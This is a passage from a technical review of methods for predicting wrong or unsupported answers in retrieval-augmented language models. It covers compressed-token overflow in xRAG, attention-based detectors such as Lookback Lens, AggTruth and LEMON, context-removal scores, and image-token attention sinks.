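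Here $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries' absolute values and $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_2$ is the vector's Euclidean length. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a sparsity of 0, (2, 0, 0, 0) has a sparsity of 1, and (3, 1, 0, 0) has a sparsity of about 0.74.

Spectral entropy is the entropy of the vector's energy across frequencies, after a discrete cosine transform rewrites the vector as a sum of waves. It is low when a few waves dominate and high for noise. Excess kurtosis measures how often extreme entries occur compared with a bell curve, for which it is 0.

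Linear classifiers using these statistics distinguished compressed tokens from ordinary ones with an ROC-AUC above 0.95 in every comparison. Sparsity was 7–34% lower in compressed tokens, and kurtosis was usually much lower. By the study's hypothesis, this means compressed tokens look more like noise than ordinary tokens do. But this is true whether or not the generator answers correctly, and the same statistics predicted overflow with an ROC-AUC of only 0.53 to 0.57. The range rose to 0.55 to 0.58 when the statistics were taken from the generator's layers.

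The spectral entropy figures need some caution. The text describes the entropy of compressed tokens as dramatically higher, but in the tables it is about 87% lower than that of tokens from uncompressed inputs, at both layers and on all three datasets. Ordinary tokens in the same compressed input differ from the compressed tokens by at most 0.1%, so their entropy is also about 87% lower. A nearby compressed token would hardly cause such a large drop, and the cause is more probably a difference in scaling. For a vector of 4,096 entries, the highest possible entropy is $\ln 4096 \approx 8.3$, and dividing by this maximum, as people often do, lowers any value by 88%. The error, if it is one, wouldn't explain the near-perfect recognition of compressed tokens, because that also holds within the same input, where kurtosis differs by more than 90%.

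It makes sense that these statistics fail to predict overflow, because a token's statistics are the same whatever the question is. A token that holds a person's birthplace but not their birth date is enough for a question about the place but useless for one about the date. Adding the same statistics for all the other tokens in the input, which include the question, raised the scores to 0.600, 0.585 and 0.633. The last of these, on HotpotQA, is slightly above the score for attention.

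### What the question adds

The best detector that works before the generator runs concatenates the passage and question embeddings, each with and without xRAG's projector applied. Most of its signal is in the unprojected embeddings, which alone give scores of 0.703, 0.687 and 0.701. Leaving the question out of the full set lowers the average score from 0.72 to 0.67.

Belikova and colleagues take this drop as evidence that overflow comes from a mismatch between what the token contains and what the question requires, so that a detector has to model how the two interact. The idea is reasonable, but their results don't establish it. Their simplest probe is linear, which means that its score is a sum of two separate parts:

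$$s(x, q) = w_x \cdot x + w_q \cdot q + b$$

Here $x$ is the document's vector, $q$ is the question's, and the weights are the same for all examples. Such a score can't represent a match between a document and a question. Suppose document A answers question 1 but not question 2, and document B answers question 2 but not question 1. A good detector would give low scores to the pairs A1 and B2, and high scores to A2 and B1. But for any linear probe,

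$$s(A,1) + s(B,2) = s(A,2) + s(B,1)$$

so it can't make both of the matching pairs score lower than both of the mismatched ones. Two larger probes that could model a match, each with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, typically changed the scores by less than a percentage point.

A simpler explanation is that some questions are harder and the question's vector shows which ones. The model may fail on questions about exact dates, or ones that take two steps of reasoning, with any compressed document. The study doesn't include a probe given only the question, which would test this. If that probe scored close to 0.72, the detector would mostly be recognising hard questions.

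The probes may also have had a small advantage over attention on SQuADv2, which has several questions about each passage. The paper describes folds balanced by label but doesn't mention keeping questions about the same passage in the same fold. If those questions were split between the training and test sets, a probe could learn in training that a passage compresses badly and recognise its vector in the test set. This can't have helped much, since the probe scores lowest on SQuADv2.

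### Whether compression settles the outcome

The probe predicts failures about as well before the generator runs as it does afterward. Belikova and colleagues infer that the damage occurs during compression and passes through the generator unchanged. But early prediction doesn't show that compression caused the failure. When the generator always picks its most probable next token, the question and the compressed token determine its answer, so a perfect predictor could use them to foresee every failure, including those the generator causes.

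Suppose a question asks how many years passed between two battles. The compressed token holds both dates, but the generator can't subtract them reliably. The probe could learn that such questions tend to fail and flag the answer before the generator runs, even though compression lost nothing.

Some of the agreement between the two stages was also inevitable. When the probe uses only document vectors, the causal mask limits the generator's layers to reworking what was in the token and any instructions before it. The scores after the generator runs (0.684, 0.665 and 0.655) are almost the same as before.

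For the question and document together, equal scores don't mean that the two probes flag the same answers. Suppose each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for overflow and other cases, and that the two detectors' errors are independent. If $z$ is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share of its area equal to the ROC-AUC, the best combination has

$$z = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$$

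Two independent detectors at 0.72 would then reach almost 0.80 combined. The probes before and after are surely not independent, since they use the same inputs, but the study doesn't test them together, so how much they overlap is unknown.

Oh and colleagues provide the best evidence on where the loss happens. They used the same xRAG model on questions about scientific papers, stored one compressed vector for each supporting passage, and trained only the generator, leaving the vectors unchanged. This raised F1 from 14.2 to 21.3. If compression alone had determined the outcome, training the generator could not have recovered anything from the document.

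Some of this gain came from shorter answers, since their average length fell from 49 tokens to 12 and F1 penalises extra words. To control for this, Oh and colleagues trained another generator with the same constant vector in place of every document, then tested it with the correct document vectors. It scored 16.3, about 5 points below the generator trained with real document vectors. The generator trained with real vectors also did worse than the original when given a vector from another paper (7.2 against 10.9), so it depended more on the vector's content. In at least some of the original failures, therefore, the token held usable information that the original generator missed.

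Compression still seems to account for most of the loss on these questions. With the same training budget, a generator that read the passages as text scored 62.5, while one that read the compressed vectors scored 21.2. More training might help a generator extract more from the vectors, but it seems unlikely to close a 41-point gap. The passages could be up to 2,048 tokens long, which is a lot to compress into a single vector. On a conversational dataset whose supporting passages averaged only 25 tokens, the generator trained on document vectors scored 66.6 without further training, although xRAG's own training had included data of that kind.

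### How much attention might add

The study compares attention with the probe but never gives both to one classifier. The statement that attention offers no meaningful improvement over the earlier features therefore rests only on a comparison of separate scores. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, combining an attention signal that scores 0.62 with a probe that scores 0.72 would give about 0.74 if the two were independent. That gain would be small, and smaller if the two overlap, as they probably do.

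The 0.62 may be too low. The features average attention over question positions and pool it across heads, and the pooling loses information about which heads matter. The logistic regression also used an extremely strong penalty on large weights. In scikit-learn, the parameter $C$ sets how much the training examples count relative to the penalty, and the study used $10^{-5}$ instead of the default of 1.

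With so strong a penalty, the weight of each feature $k$ is approximately

$$w_k \approx C\, n\, \bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\,(\mu_k^{+} - \mu_k^{-})$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\bar{p}$ is the share of overflow, and $\mu_k^{+}$ and $\mu_k^{-}$ are the feature's averages in overflow and other cases. With 5,000 examples and 30% overflow, a feature whose averages differ by half a standard deviation gets a weight of only 0.005. The tiny weights don't matter for the ROC-AUC, because scaling them all up leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The trouble is that each weight depends only on its own feature, so the classifier can't use one feature to correct another.

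Question length shows why this could matter. Suppose the two groups differ in how strongly the generator draws on the token, with averages 0.6 standard deviations apart, and attention mass equals this quantity minus question length, which varies just as much. Mass alone then gives an ROC-AUC of 0.62, while a classifier that added the length back would reach 0.66. But if length has the same average in both groups, the strong penalty gives it a weight of about zero, and the score stays at 0.62. Entropy tends to rise with input length, so it could have corrected for length here.

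The team chose its settings on SQuADv2's validation data, so a weaker penalty may have done no better there, but they used the same settings on the other two datasets without retuning. Refitting the attention features with a weaker penalty, a separate feature for each head, and the probe's output as an additional feature would be an easy way to find out how much attention adds.

### What the overflow label mixes together

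In words, the study describes overflow as the point where compressed tokens no longer hold enough information to answer the question. The formula records only whether a correct answer became wrong. The two can come apart in both directions:

| Does the token hold the answer? | What the generator does | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | uses the token | right | no overflow |
| yes | ignores or misreads the token | wrong | overflow |
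| no | answers from memory | right | no overflow |
| no | guesses | wrong | overflow |

Answers from memory must be common on TriviaQA. Oh and colleagues ran the released xRAG model on 11,313 of its questions and counted how often the output contained an accepted answer. The rate was 57.0% with no document, 65.7% with the compressed token, 65.9% with the full text, and 56.5% with the token of a passage retrieved for another question. If 74% of the questions answered correctly without a document stay correct with the full text, which is the average reported for xRAG's four datasets, the generator can answer nearly two thirds of the questions that pass the study's filter without any document. On those questions, a token that had lost all the information in its passage would often still get the label "no overflow".

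A generator may attend little to the compressed token both when it answers correctly from memory and when it answers wrongly because it missed a useful token, so low attention would be common among right and wrong answers. Suppose attention identified ignored tokens perfectly but distinguished other failures from right answers no better than chance. If ignored tokens caused 24% of overflow cases, the ROC-AUC would be $0.24 \times 1 + 0.76 \times 0.5 = 0.62$. The observed score is therefore compatible with attention being either an excellent sign of one fairly rare kind of failure or a weak sign of all kinds.

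The probe's score is limited for the same reason. If half of all overflow cases were unrelated to lost information, a detector that recognised lossy tokens with an ROC-AUC of 0.90 would reach only about 0.70 against this label.

Some overflow cases may occur because changing the input flipped the answer, even though the token kept the needed information and the generator used it. On TriviaQA, the rates of correct answers from the compressed token and the full text differ by only 0.14 percentage points. So for almost every question that the generator got right only from the full text, there was another that it got right only from the compressed token. The study's filter keeps the first kind and discards the second. Many questions are probably borderline, and any change to the input may flip the answer. If the generator would answer a question correctly under 60% of small changes to the prompt,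 then 40% of such questions would fail after passing the filter, even with a perfect compressor. Running the full text again with a reworded instruction would show how many answers flip without compression.

This explanation is less plausible for HotpotQA. In *xRAG*, the accuracy gap between the full text and the compressed token means that at least 12% of the questions answered correctly from the full text must have been answered incorrectly from the token.

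The substring test also adds some noise, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an accepted one. Oh and colleagues found that increasing only the number of questions processed at once, from one to four, changed 9,905 of the 11,313 answers given without a document. The share containing an accepted answer rose from 51.6% to 57.0%, possibly because the released code keeps generating text until every answer in a batch is finished. The same change reversed the order of the two conditions that define overflow. With one question at a time, the compressed token scored 63.0% and the full text 61.3%, but with four at a time, the compressed token scored very slightly lower than the full text.

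Running each question once more without the document would give a cleaner label. If the generator can't answer a question without the document, a right answer with the compressed token is much better evidence that the token supplied information. Attention might predict wrong answers better on these questions, since few of the right answers would come from memory.

### Other compressors

Belikova et al. expect their method to give similar results elsewhere, but no one seems to have published a replication on another compressor. Oh et al. cite the study and use the same model, but they measure how scores change when they replace the compressed token, and don't test whether attention to it predicts wrong answers.

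Related work mostly tries to avoid overflow by choosing how far to compress. In *PoC* (2026), the user sets a minimum level of performance instead of a compression rate, and a predictor estimates how far an existing compressor can go without falling below it. This predictor doesn't use the question. In the xRAG study, document features alone predicted individual failures worse than document and question features together, so a method like PoC may be better suited to average performance than to single answers. *ATACompressor* (2026) uses a model's internal states to estimate how much of a text is relevant to the task, and adjusts the compression rate accordingly.

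Attention could be more informative in systems with several compressed tokens per document, because a detector could check whether the generator's attention was concentrated on a few of them or spread evenly. A generator trained together with its compressor might also learn to attend to the compressed tokens mainly when the answer depends on them, which a frozen generator like xRAG's could not learn.

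## Whether attention to retrieved text or images predicts unsupported answers

An answer is unsupported if the retrieved text or image doesn't back it up, even if the answer is correct. Suppose a retrieved passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1934. The answer "1932" would be wrong even though the passage supports it, and the correct answer would count as unsupported. The overflow study predicted wrong answers, whereas most research on attention to readable text predicts unsupported ones. For example, *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) used labels that counted a correct explanation of DNA replication as unsupported because the passage didn't contain it. A high score for predicting unsupported answers therefore doesn't show that attention would predict wrong answers equally well.

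Detectors for readable text often score higher than the roughly 0.62 that attention features reached on overflow. The different label may explain some of the gap, but these detectors also mostly measure attention from the answer instead of the question, and keep a separate number for every head.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model inventing a detail attends less to its input and more to the words it has just written. When the model is about to write its $t$-th token, each head has an attention weight $a_i$ for each of the $N$ input tokens and each of the $t-1$ answer tokens so far. Chuang and colleagues average the weights within each group and compare the averages:

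$$A_t(\text{context}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad A_t(\text{new}) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_j$$

$$\text{LR}_t = \frac{A_t(\text{context})}{A_t(\text{context}) + A_t(\text{new})}$$

This ratio, called the lookback ratio, is near 1 when the head attends mainly to the input and near 0 when it attends mainly to its own answer. Because the ratio uses averages, a head that gives every token the same weight has a ratio of 0.5, however long the input and the answer are.

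Attention sinks shift the lookback ratio away from this neutral point, because the context is the whole prompt, including the instructions and the first token. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens, the answer has 50 so far, and a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other 549. Its lookback ratio is 0.84, even though it attends equally to each document token and each answer token. A high ratio can therefore mean either that a head is attending to the document or that it is doing almost nothing.

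A classifier can partly adjust for this, because it takes each head's ratio as a separate input. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each generated token gives 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a span of the answer and fit a logistic regression to the averages. The regression learns one coefficient per head and outputs the probability that the span is supported.

### Known spans and sliding windows

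To train the classifier, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions with documents supplied. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported parts, which appeared in about half the summaries and a third of the answers.

They tested the classifier in two ways. In the easier test, the spans were already cut along the boundaries GPT-4o had marked, so each was entirely supported or entirely unsupported. In the harder test, an eight-token window moved along the text and counted as unsupported if any part of it was. The table gives ROC-AUC scores on the kind of task the classifier hadn't trained on. The entailment model, which others trained on about 731,000 examples, judges whether one text follows from another.

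| Detector | Known spans: questions to summaries | Known spans: summaries to questions | Windows: questions to summaries | Windows: summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| probe on layer-28 hidden vectors | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

The scores of about 0.66 are the relevant ones for a working system, because nobody knows where an invented claim begins and ends before finding it. On known spans, attention and the hidden-vector probe do about equally well, and each scores higher in one direction of transfer. Attention has a clear advantage only on the windows, where the probe's transfer scores are not far above chance.

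Within a single task, the probe outperformed Lookback Lens on the windows, scoring 0.973 and 0.952 against 0.871 and 0.853. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the probe overfits. Hidden vectors contain a lot of information about a text's topic and wording, so a probe can learn that certain topics go with errors, which doesn't help on a new task. Overlapping windows make this easier because neighbouring ones share seven of their eight tokens.

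A detector that scores 0.66 can still be useful. Chuang and colleagues had the model write eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that Lookback Lens rated best, and repeated the process. On a new set of news articles, this raised the share of fully supported summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The same procedure with the layer-28 probe gave 48.9%.

### A retest, and some repairs

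Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, retrained Lookback Lens on Llama-2 with their own prompt and got weaker results when they trained it on summaries and tested it on questions. It scored 0.52, which is close to guessing. They suspected that Lookback Lens's ratio depends too much on the rest of the prompt, since it counts attention to the instructions and the question as attention to context.

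*AggTruth* counts only the attention from answer tokens to the retrieved passage. It summarises each head's weights on the passage in one of four ways:

- the sum, which is the attention mass on the passage
- the entropy
- the average cosine similarity between this head's weights and those of the other heads in its layer
- the Jensen–Shannon distance between this head's weights and the layer's average

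Matys and colleagues chose the cosine similarity because they expected heads to become more alike when the model lacks a clear focus. With the distance, they treated unsupported text as an outlier and hoped to recognise it by how stable the attention distributions are across layers. The distance did best on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the sum did best on Gemma-2-9B. They recommend the sum as a default because it is stable and takes little compute.

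They also tried several ways of discarding unhelpful heads. For Llama-2, the scores with the sum were:

| Detector | Questions to XSum | Questions to CNN/DM | Summaries to HotpotQA | Summaries to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| attention mass, all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |
| attention mass, selected heads | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |

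XSum and CNN/DM are collections of news articles with summaries. The results in the bottom row are a little optimistic, because Matys and colleagues picked the best selection method by its results on the test sets. Without any selection, attention mass did worse than Lookback Lens on XSum. The large improvement on questions doesn't depend on selection, though.

*AggTruth* makes two further corrections that matter for anyone measuring attention from the answer. The first is to match each word with the right attention weights. A model computes its attention before it picks the next word, so the weights are the same whether it then picks "Tuesday" or "Sunday". The word affects attention only at the following step, once it is part of the input, so Matys and colleagues describe each word by the weights from that step.

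Shifting the measurement by one position makes little difference in a span of eight words, but it determines what the detector measures in an answer of one or two words. When the model is about to write its first word, there is no earlier answer text to compare with, so the lookback ratio is 1 in every head in the version that Bar-Shalom and colleagues use. For a one-token answer from xRAG, the ratio would contain no information unless someone shifted the measurement.

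The other correction is for length, since a passage's share of attention tends to fall as the answer grows. If the input contains a 500-token passage and 50 other tokens, and all attention scores are equal, the passage gets 0.91 of the attention at the start of the answer and 0.67 after 200 more tokens. A detector could mistake this drop for a sign that the model is relying less on the passage. Matys and colleagues give the classifier the passage's share of the input's length as an extra feature, so it can adjust for the drop.

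### Why separate heads help

In Chuang and colleagues' logistic regression, a positive coefficient means that a head attends more to the input when the text is supported. Many coefficients were negative, so those heads attended more to the model's own words when the text was supported. Chuang and colleagues guess that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself.

They then retrained the detector on smaller sets of heads. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, using known spans, the detector scored 0.853 with all 1,024 heads and 0.828 with the 100 whose coefficients were largest in absolute value. It scored 0.754 with only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, and 0.744 with only the 100 with the most negative.

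Averaging over heads would lose much of this information. If a positive head has a ratio of 0.7 for supported text and 0.5 for unsupported text, and a negative head has ratios of 0.3 and 0.5, each head separates the two kinds of text perfectly, but their average is 0.5 for both. The pooled features in the xRAG study can have the same problem, although the maximum, minimum and standard deviation recover part of what the mean loses.

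Matys and colleagues found less cancellation. For most of their models and datasets, more than half of the heads attended significantly more to the passage when the text was supported. Their results may differ because they count only attention to the passage, while the lookback ratio also depends on attention to the answer and to the first token.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from weighting heads. A weighted sum of each head's attention to the source beat the plain mean by 0.43 to 0.52 in ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.52 means the plain mean scored 0.48 or lower, which is below chance (0.5). The weights are all positive, and a single sign in front of the sum sets its direction. If supported answers draw more attention to the source, using the raw mean as a score for *unsupported*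 answers ranks them backwards, and reversing it would turn an ROC-AUC of 0.25, for example, into 0.75. Much of the gain could come from this reversal rather than from weighting heads.

The choice of layers also matters. Chuang and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on four layers at a time. When it was trained on questions and tested on summaries, layers 13–16 scored 0.812 and layers 17–20 scored 0.808, while the first four scored 0.696 and the last four 0.664. The xRAG study used only two layers, one of which was the last.

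Attention at answer positions can also show where in the answer the model stopped drawing on the document, whereas attention at question positions is fixed before the answer is written and can only show that an error is likely. This advantage is greatest for summaries and long answers, in which one invented detail may appear among twenty supported ones, and would be smaller for xRAG's short answers. No one seems to have tried per-head features from answer positions on a compressed token, so how much they would add is unknown.

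### Detectors for a model they haven't seen

A detector with one coefficient per head works only if each head keeps its role, which is a reasonable assumption within one model but not between models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models had described a restaurant from a data record that listed it as closed on Monday, with varying opening hours, and both wrote that it kept the same hours from Monday to Sunday. At the invented word "Sunday", Bar-Shalom and colleagues computed the lookback ratio of every head and paired the two models' heads by position in the model. The correlation over the 1,024 pairs was 0.04. Across 104 invented words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

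This isn't surprising, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with their matrices, leaves the layer's function unchanged, and training is no more likely to put a given role in head 13 than in head 7. So a coefficient learned for head 13 of layer 30 in Llama multiplies the output of an unrelated head in Mistral.

Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B to the 1,024 heads of the 7B model, using texts run through both models, so that a detector trained on the 7B model could be applied to the 13B model. This detector scored 0.735 and 0.782 on the 13B model's known spans, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for a detector trained on the 13B model itself.

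LEMON removes the dependence on numbering altogether. It treats the text as a graph, in which the nodes are tokens (or groups of eight answer tokens) and the connections are attention weights of at least 0.1. In its simpler version, the same small neural network processes each head's pattern of connections separately. Only after that does LEMON average over heads:

$$\hat{y}_n = \text{MLP}\left(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{h}_n^{(\ell,h)}\right)$$

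Here $\mathbf{h}_n^{(\ell,h)}$ is what the network computes for node $n$ from one head, $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and heads per layer, and MLP is another small network that produces the score. Because the formula sums over heads, the score doesn't depend on their order, and models with different numbers of heads can share one detector.

Averaging the network's outputs loses less information than averaging the raw weights. Suppose two heads have masses of 0.02 and 0.60 in one case and 0.31 each in another. The raw mean is 0.31 in both cases. If the network squares each mass first, the means are 0.18 and 0.10, which distinguishes the cases. However, LEMON still can't learn that one particular head is reliable, which is what Lookback Lens does best.

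Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on 16 models and six datasets. The main test used RAGTruth, which consists of summaries, answers and business descriptions with the unsupported parts marked. They trained each detector on the outputs of five models and tested it on a sixth, then rotated. The average scores were:

| Detector | ROC-AUC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| probe on hidden vectors | 0.514 |
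| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens, after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| probability the model gave its own words | 0.598 |
| LEMON network given only those probabilities | 0.645 |
| LEMON without the probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback Lens does no better than guessing here, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.04. The lower rows show that LEMON's success is only partly due to attention. A network given only the probabilities the model assigned to its own words does nearly as well as one given only attention, and a network given both scores about four points higher than the better of the two.

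Lookback Lens's performance recovers once it has labels from the new model. With ten labelled examples, it was about two points behind a version of LEMON adapted to the same examples, and with more examples the two were about equal. LEMON therefore has little advantage for an operator who always runs the same generator and can label some of its answers, but a large one for an operator who frequently changes generators.

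Scores varied widely between models. On question answering, LEMON averaged 0.834 for the three models whose answers had RAGTruth's original labels, and 0.688 for the three whose answers Bar-Shalom and colleagues had labelled with another language model. They checked 90 examples and found that this labeller often marked supported text as unsupported, mostly in business descriptions and answers to questions. These errors may explain part of the difference, though the models also differ in other ways.

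The remaining tests have less to do with retrieved text. In two datasets, ten other models answered questions from memory, with no document to attend to. LEMON scored 0.677 at detecting false claims, against 0.538 for word probability. LEMON must therefore be partly measuring a general sign of error rather than a failure to use the context. On the sixth dataset, the task was to predict whether the model would comply with a harmful request that had a hostile suffix. The better of LEMON's two versions scored 0.650, against 0.585 for average attention to the instructions.

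### Pairing attention with the model's own knowledge

Low attention to a document is more worrying if the model is relying on stored knowledge instead. ReDeEP, which Singh and colleagues describe and use as their main point of comparison, tries to measure the use of both context and stored knowledge. It computes an External Context Score from heads that copy information from the context, and a Parametric Knowledge Score from feed-forward networks (the small networks that transform each position separately) that add stored knowledge. A regression combines the two scores. An answer looks most suspicious when the copying heads contribute little and the stored knowledge contributes a lot. ReDeEP's ROC-AUC on RAGTruth was 0.733 for tokens and 0.746 for longer chunks.

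A model needs neither the document nor much stored knowledge to write "of the", so low attention to the document could make those words look unsupported. Also measuring the use of stored knowledge addresses this ambiguity. But an answer can draw on both the document and stored knowledge and still be fully supported if the two agree.

Singh and colleagues extended the idea to eighteen kinds of feature and scored between 0.814 and 0.837 on RAGTruth. Their lead over ReDeEP doesn't show how much attention contributes, because their features also include word overlap with the source and the output of a separately trained detector of unsupported text. However, in one of their classifiers, the individual heads' attention to the source accounted for about half of the feature importance.

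Singh and colleagues gave the source, the question and the finished answer to a different model from the one that wrote the answer, and used only this reader's internal activity. The readers had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. With Gemma-2-9B as the reader, the detector scored 0.849 on answers by GPT-4. The reader's attention shows how well the answer fits the source, because its heads can attend to the corresponding text when an answer repeats or paraphrases the source. It can't show how GPT-4 used the document.

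The same could be true when a generator's own attention predicts unsupported text. The generator also processes each sentence it has written, and its heads may attend to the source because the sentence matches it, whether or not the source influenced the sentence. Predictive success is therefore weak evidence that attention measures reliance. The AT2 ablation experiments described earlier are a much more direct test.

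### Attention left on the instruction

All these detectors need an answer to examine. In *AttnComp*, Luo, Cao and Luo (2025) instead judged the retrieved documents, using attention from the question as the xRAG study did. They noticed that attention to the first context token, which acts as a sink, rises as the documents become less relevant.

*AttnComp* turns this into a usable signal. It runs the first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on an instruction, the retrieved documents and the question. An extra attention layer then computes how much the question's tokens attend to each part, averaged over those tokens. Training adjusts only this extra layer. It rewards attention to relevant documents when there are any, and attention to the instruction when there are none. The confidence in the eventual answer is

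$$p = 1 - s_{\text{ins}}$$

where $s_{\text{ins}}$ is the share of attention that the question gives to the instruction. If the instruction gets 0.85, the documents are probably poor and the confidence is 0.15.

On HotpotQA, answers with confidence below 0.1 had an average F1 of 0.13, and those with confidence above 0.9 had an average of 0.91. Across individual answers, however, the correlation between confidence and F1 was only 0.35, so confidence accounts for about 12% of the variation in F1. Most answers presumably fall between the extremes, where confidence is much less predictive. Luo and colleagues report confidence results only for HotpotQA, which is also where the training data came from.

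The training was necessary because, without it, some documents still drew high attention even when all of them were irrelevant. This is relevant to xRAG, whose frozen generator never learned to assign low attention to a useless compressed token. It also suggests that measuring attention from question positions could work if the attention is trained for it. But *AttnComp* measures whether the documents are relevant, and a model can still misread a relevant document.

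### Removing the context instead

Several detectors from 2026 skip attention and test how much the context matters by taking it away. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, keeps the finished answer fixed and asks a language model how probable each sentence is with the retrieved text and without it. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

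$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_i}{p_i'}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the sentence's $i$-th token when the model can see the retrieved text, and $p_i'$ is its probability when the model can't. Suppose the three tokens of a short claim have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 with the document, and 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9 without it. The gap is 0.86, almost all of it from the first token. For an invented claim, the probabilities might be 0.20, 0.7 and 0.9 with the document and 0.18, 0.7 and 0.9 without it, which gives a gap of 0.04. A small gap raises the alarm.

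This method needs no training and scored between 0.717 and 0.745 on RAGTruth's sentences, depending on which of six models was used. Adding further measurements and a small classifier raised the best score to 0.773. On the same sentences, MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts against a text, scored 0.831, and a large language model used as a judge scored 0.853.

The gap works least well when a model can answer from memory. On RAGBench, a set of short factual questions, it scored only 0.603. If the scoring model has already learned a supported answer, that answer stays probable without the document, so the gap can't distinguish it from an unsupported one. xRAG's questions are also of this kind. Attention might do better here, since a model can attend to a fact in the document even if it has already learned it, but Bouke didn't test attention-based detectors.

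Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, make the same comparison with hidden vectors instead of probabilities. An open model reads the answer with the documents and again without them, and the detector uses the change in each answer token's final vector, $\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i^{\text{no-ref}}$. Attention has a supporting role. A later word may depend on the documents only through an earlier part of the answer, so CORTEX also computes

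$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that answer token $i$ pays to the earlier answer token $j$. The sum estimates how much document influence reached the token through earlier words, and $c_i$ is what remains. A classifier receives both $\Delta h_i$ and $c_i$, so it can recognise a word that is supported indirectly. A last step smooths the scores, since unsupported words usually come in runs.

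On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, CORTEX scored 0.924 to 0.937 at the token level across three readers. An ordinary probe on the reader's hidden vectors, computed only with the documents present, scored 0.882 to 0.888. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the change in the vectors alone gave 0.907, adding $c_i$ raised the score to 0.916, and smoothing raised it to 0.937. Smoothing would work with any token-level detector, so the gain from comparing readings with and without the documents is smaller than the final scores suggest.

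Removing the context is closer to a test of reliance than reading attention weights is. But in both studies, the model that does the reading generally isn't the one that wrote the answer. The studies therefore measure whether the text depends on the document for the reading model, and the model that wrote it may have produced it some other way. Neither study compares its method with Lookback Lens or *AggTruth*, and the scores above come from different samples and different units of text, so we can't tell whether removal works better than attention, or by how much.

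### Image tokens

The same problem arises in models that take images, because people can't read the image tokens. A vision encoder cuts a picture into patches and produces a vector for each, and a projector maps these vectors into the generator's token embedding space, much as xRAG's projector does with a passage. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied model of this kind, uses 576 image tokens. An unsupported answer typically mentions an object that isn't in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows only a plate of food.

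Attention to the image seems to help detect invented objects. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words for real objects attended more to the image than words for invented ones in the middle layers, where these models move visual information into the text. The middle layers also performed well in Lookback Lens. Jiang and colleagues also found that invented objects often arise when different heads attend to inconsistent things in the picture. The model may be attending closely to a plate when it writes "fork", so high total attention to the image doesn't always mean that the object is there.

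Some image tokens also act as attention sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that these tokens draw heavy attention whatever the text is about, even though they show nothing relevant. Removing them hardly affected the models' performance, but moving their surplus attention to the other image tokens improved it.

These sinks can hide the signal that a detector needs. Suppose the image tokens get 0.30 of a head's attention, of which 0.25 goes to a few sinks. If attention to the other patches halves, from 0.05 to 0.025, the total falls only to 0.275. One can find the sinks among hundreds of image tokens and leave them out, but xRAG has a single token, and the weights from one run aren't enough to separate the attention it draws as a sink from the attention it draws for its content.

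### When the document is wrong

Suppose now that the retriever found only the passage about the bridge, and the model answers "1932" from it. The model's heads attend to the right sentence, the answer becomes much less probable when the passage is removed, and *AttnComp* would give high confidence because the passage is plainly relevant. The answer is false, but every detector in this section should pass it, because they check whether the passage supports the answer, and it does. Bouke notes that the context-sensitivity score doesn't flag a sentence that is faithful to a wrong passage, and Furumai and colleagues likewise say that CORTEX doesn't judge truth.

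A rough calculation shows how much this can cost. Take 100 answers, divided like this:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70 | 10 |
| False | 8 | 12 |

A perfect detector of unsupported answers flags the 22 answers in the right-hand column. When used to detect false answers, it has an ROC-AUC of only 0.74, because it misses eight false answers and flags ten true ones. If misleading documents made 12 of the true, supported answers false, this ROC-AUC would drop to 0.61, although the detector would still detect unsupported answers perfectly.

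When the retrieved document is misleading, a detector that treats low attention to the context as suspicious can flag the true answers and pass the false ones. A model that follows the document gives a false answer with strong attention to the context, while a model that answers "1934" from memory instead gives a true answer with low attention. Such cases aren't rare, since the full text also turned right answers into wrong ones in the xRAG experiments.

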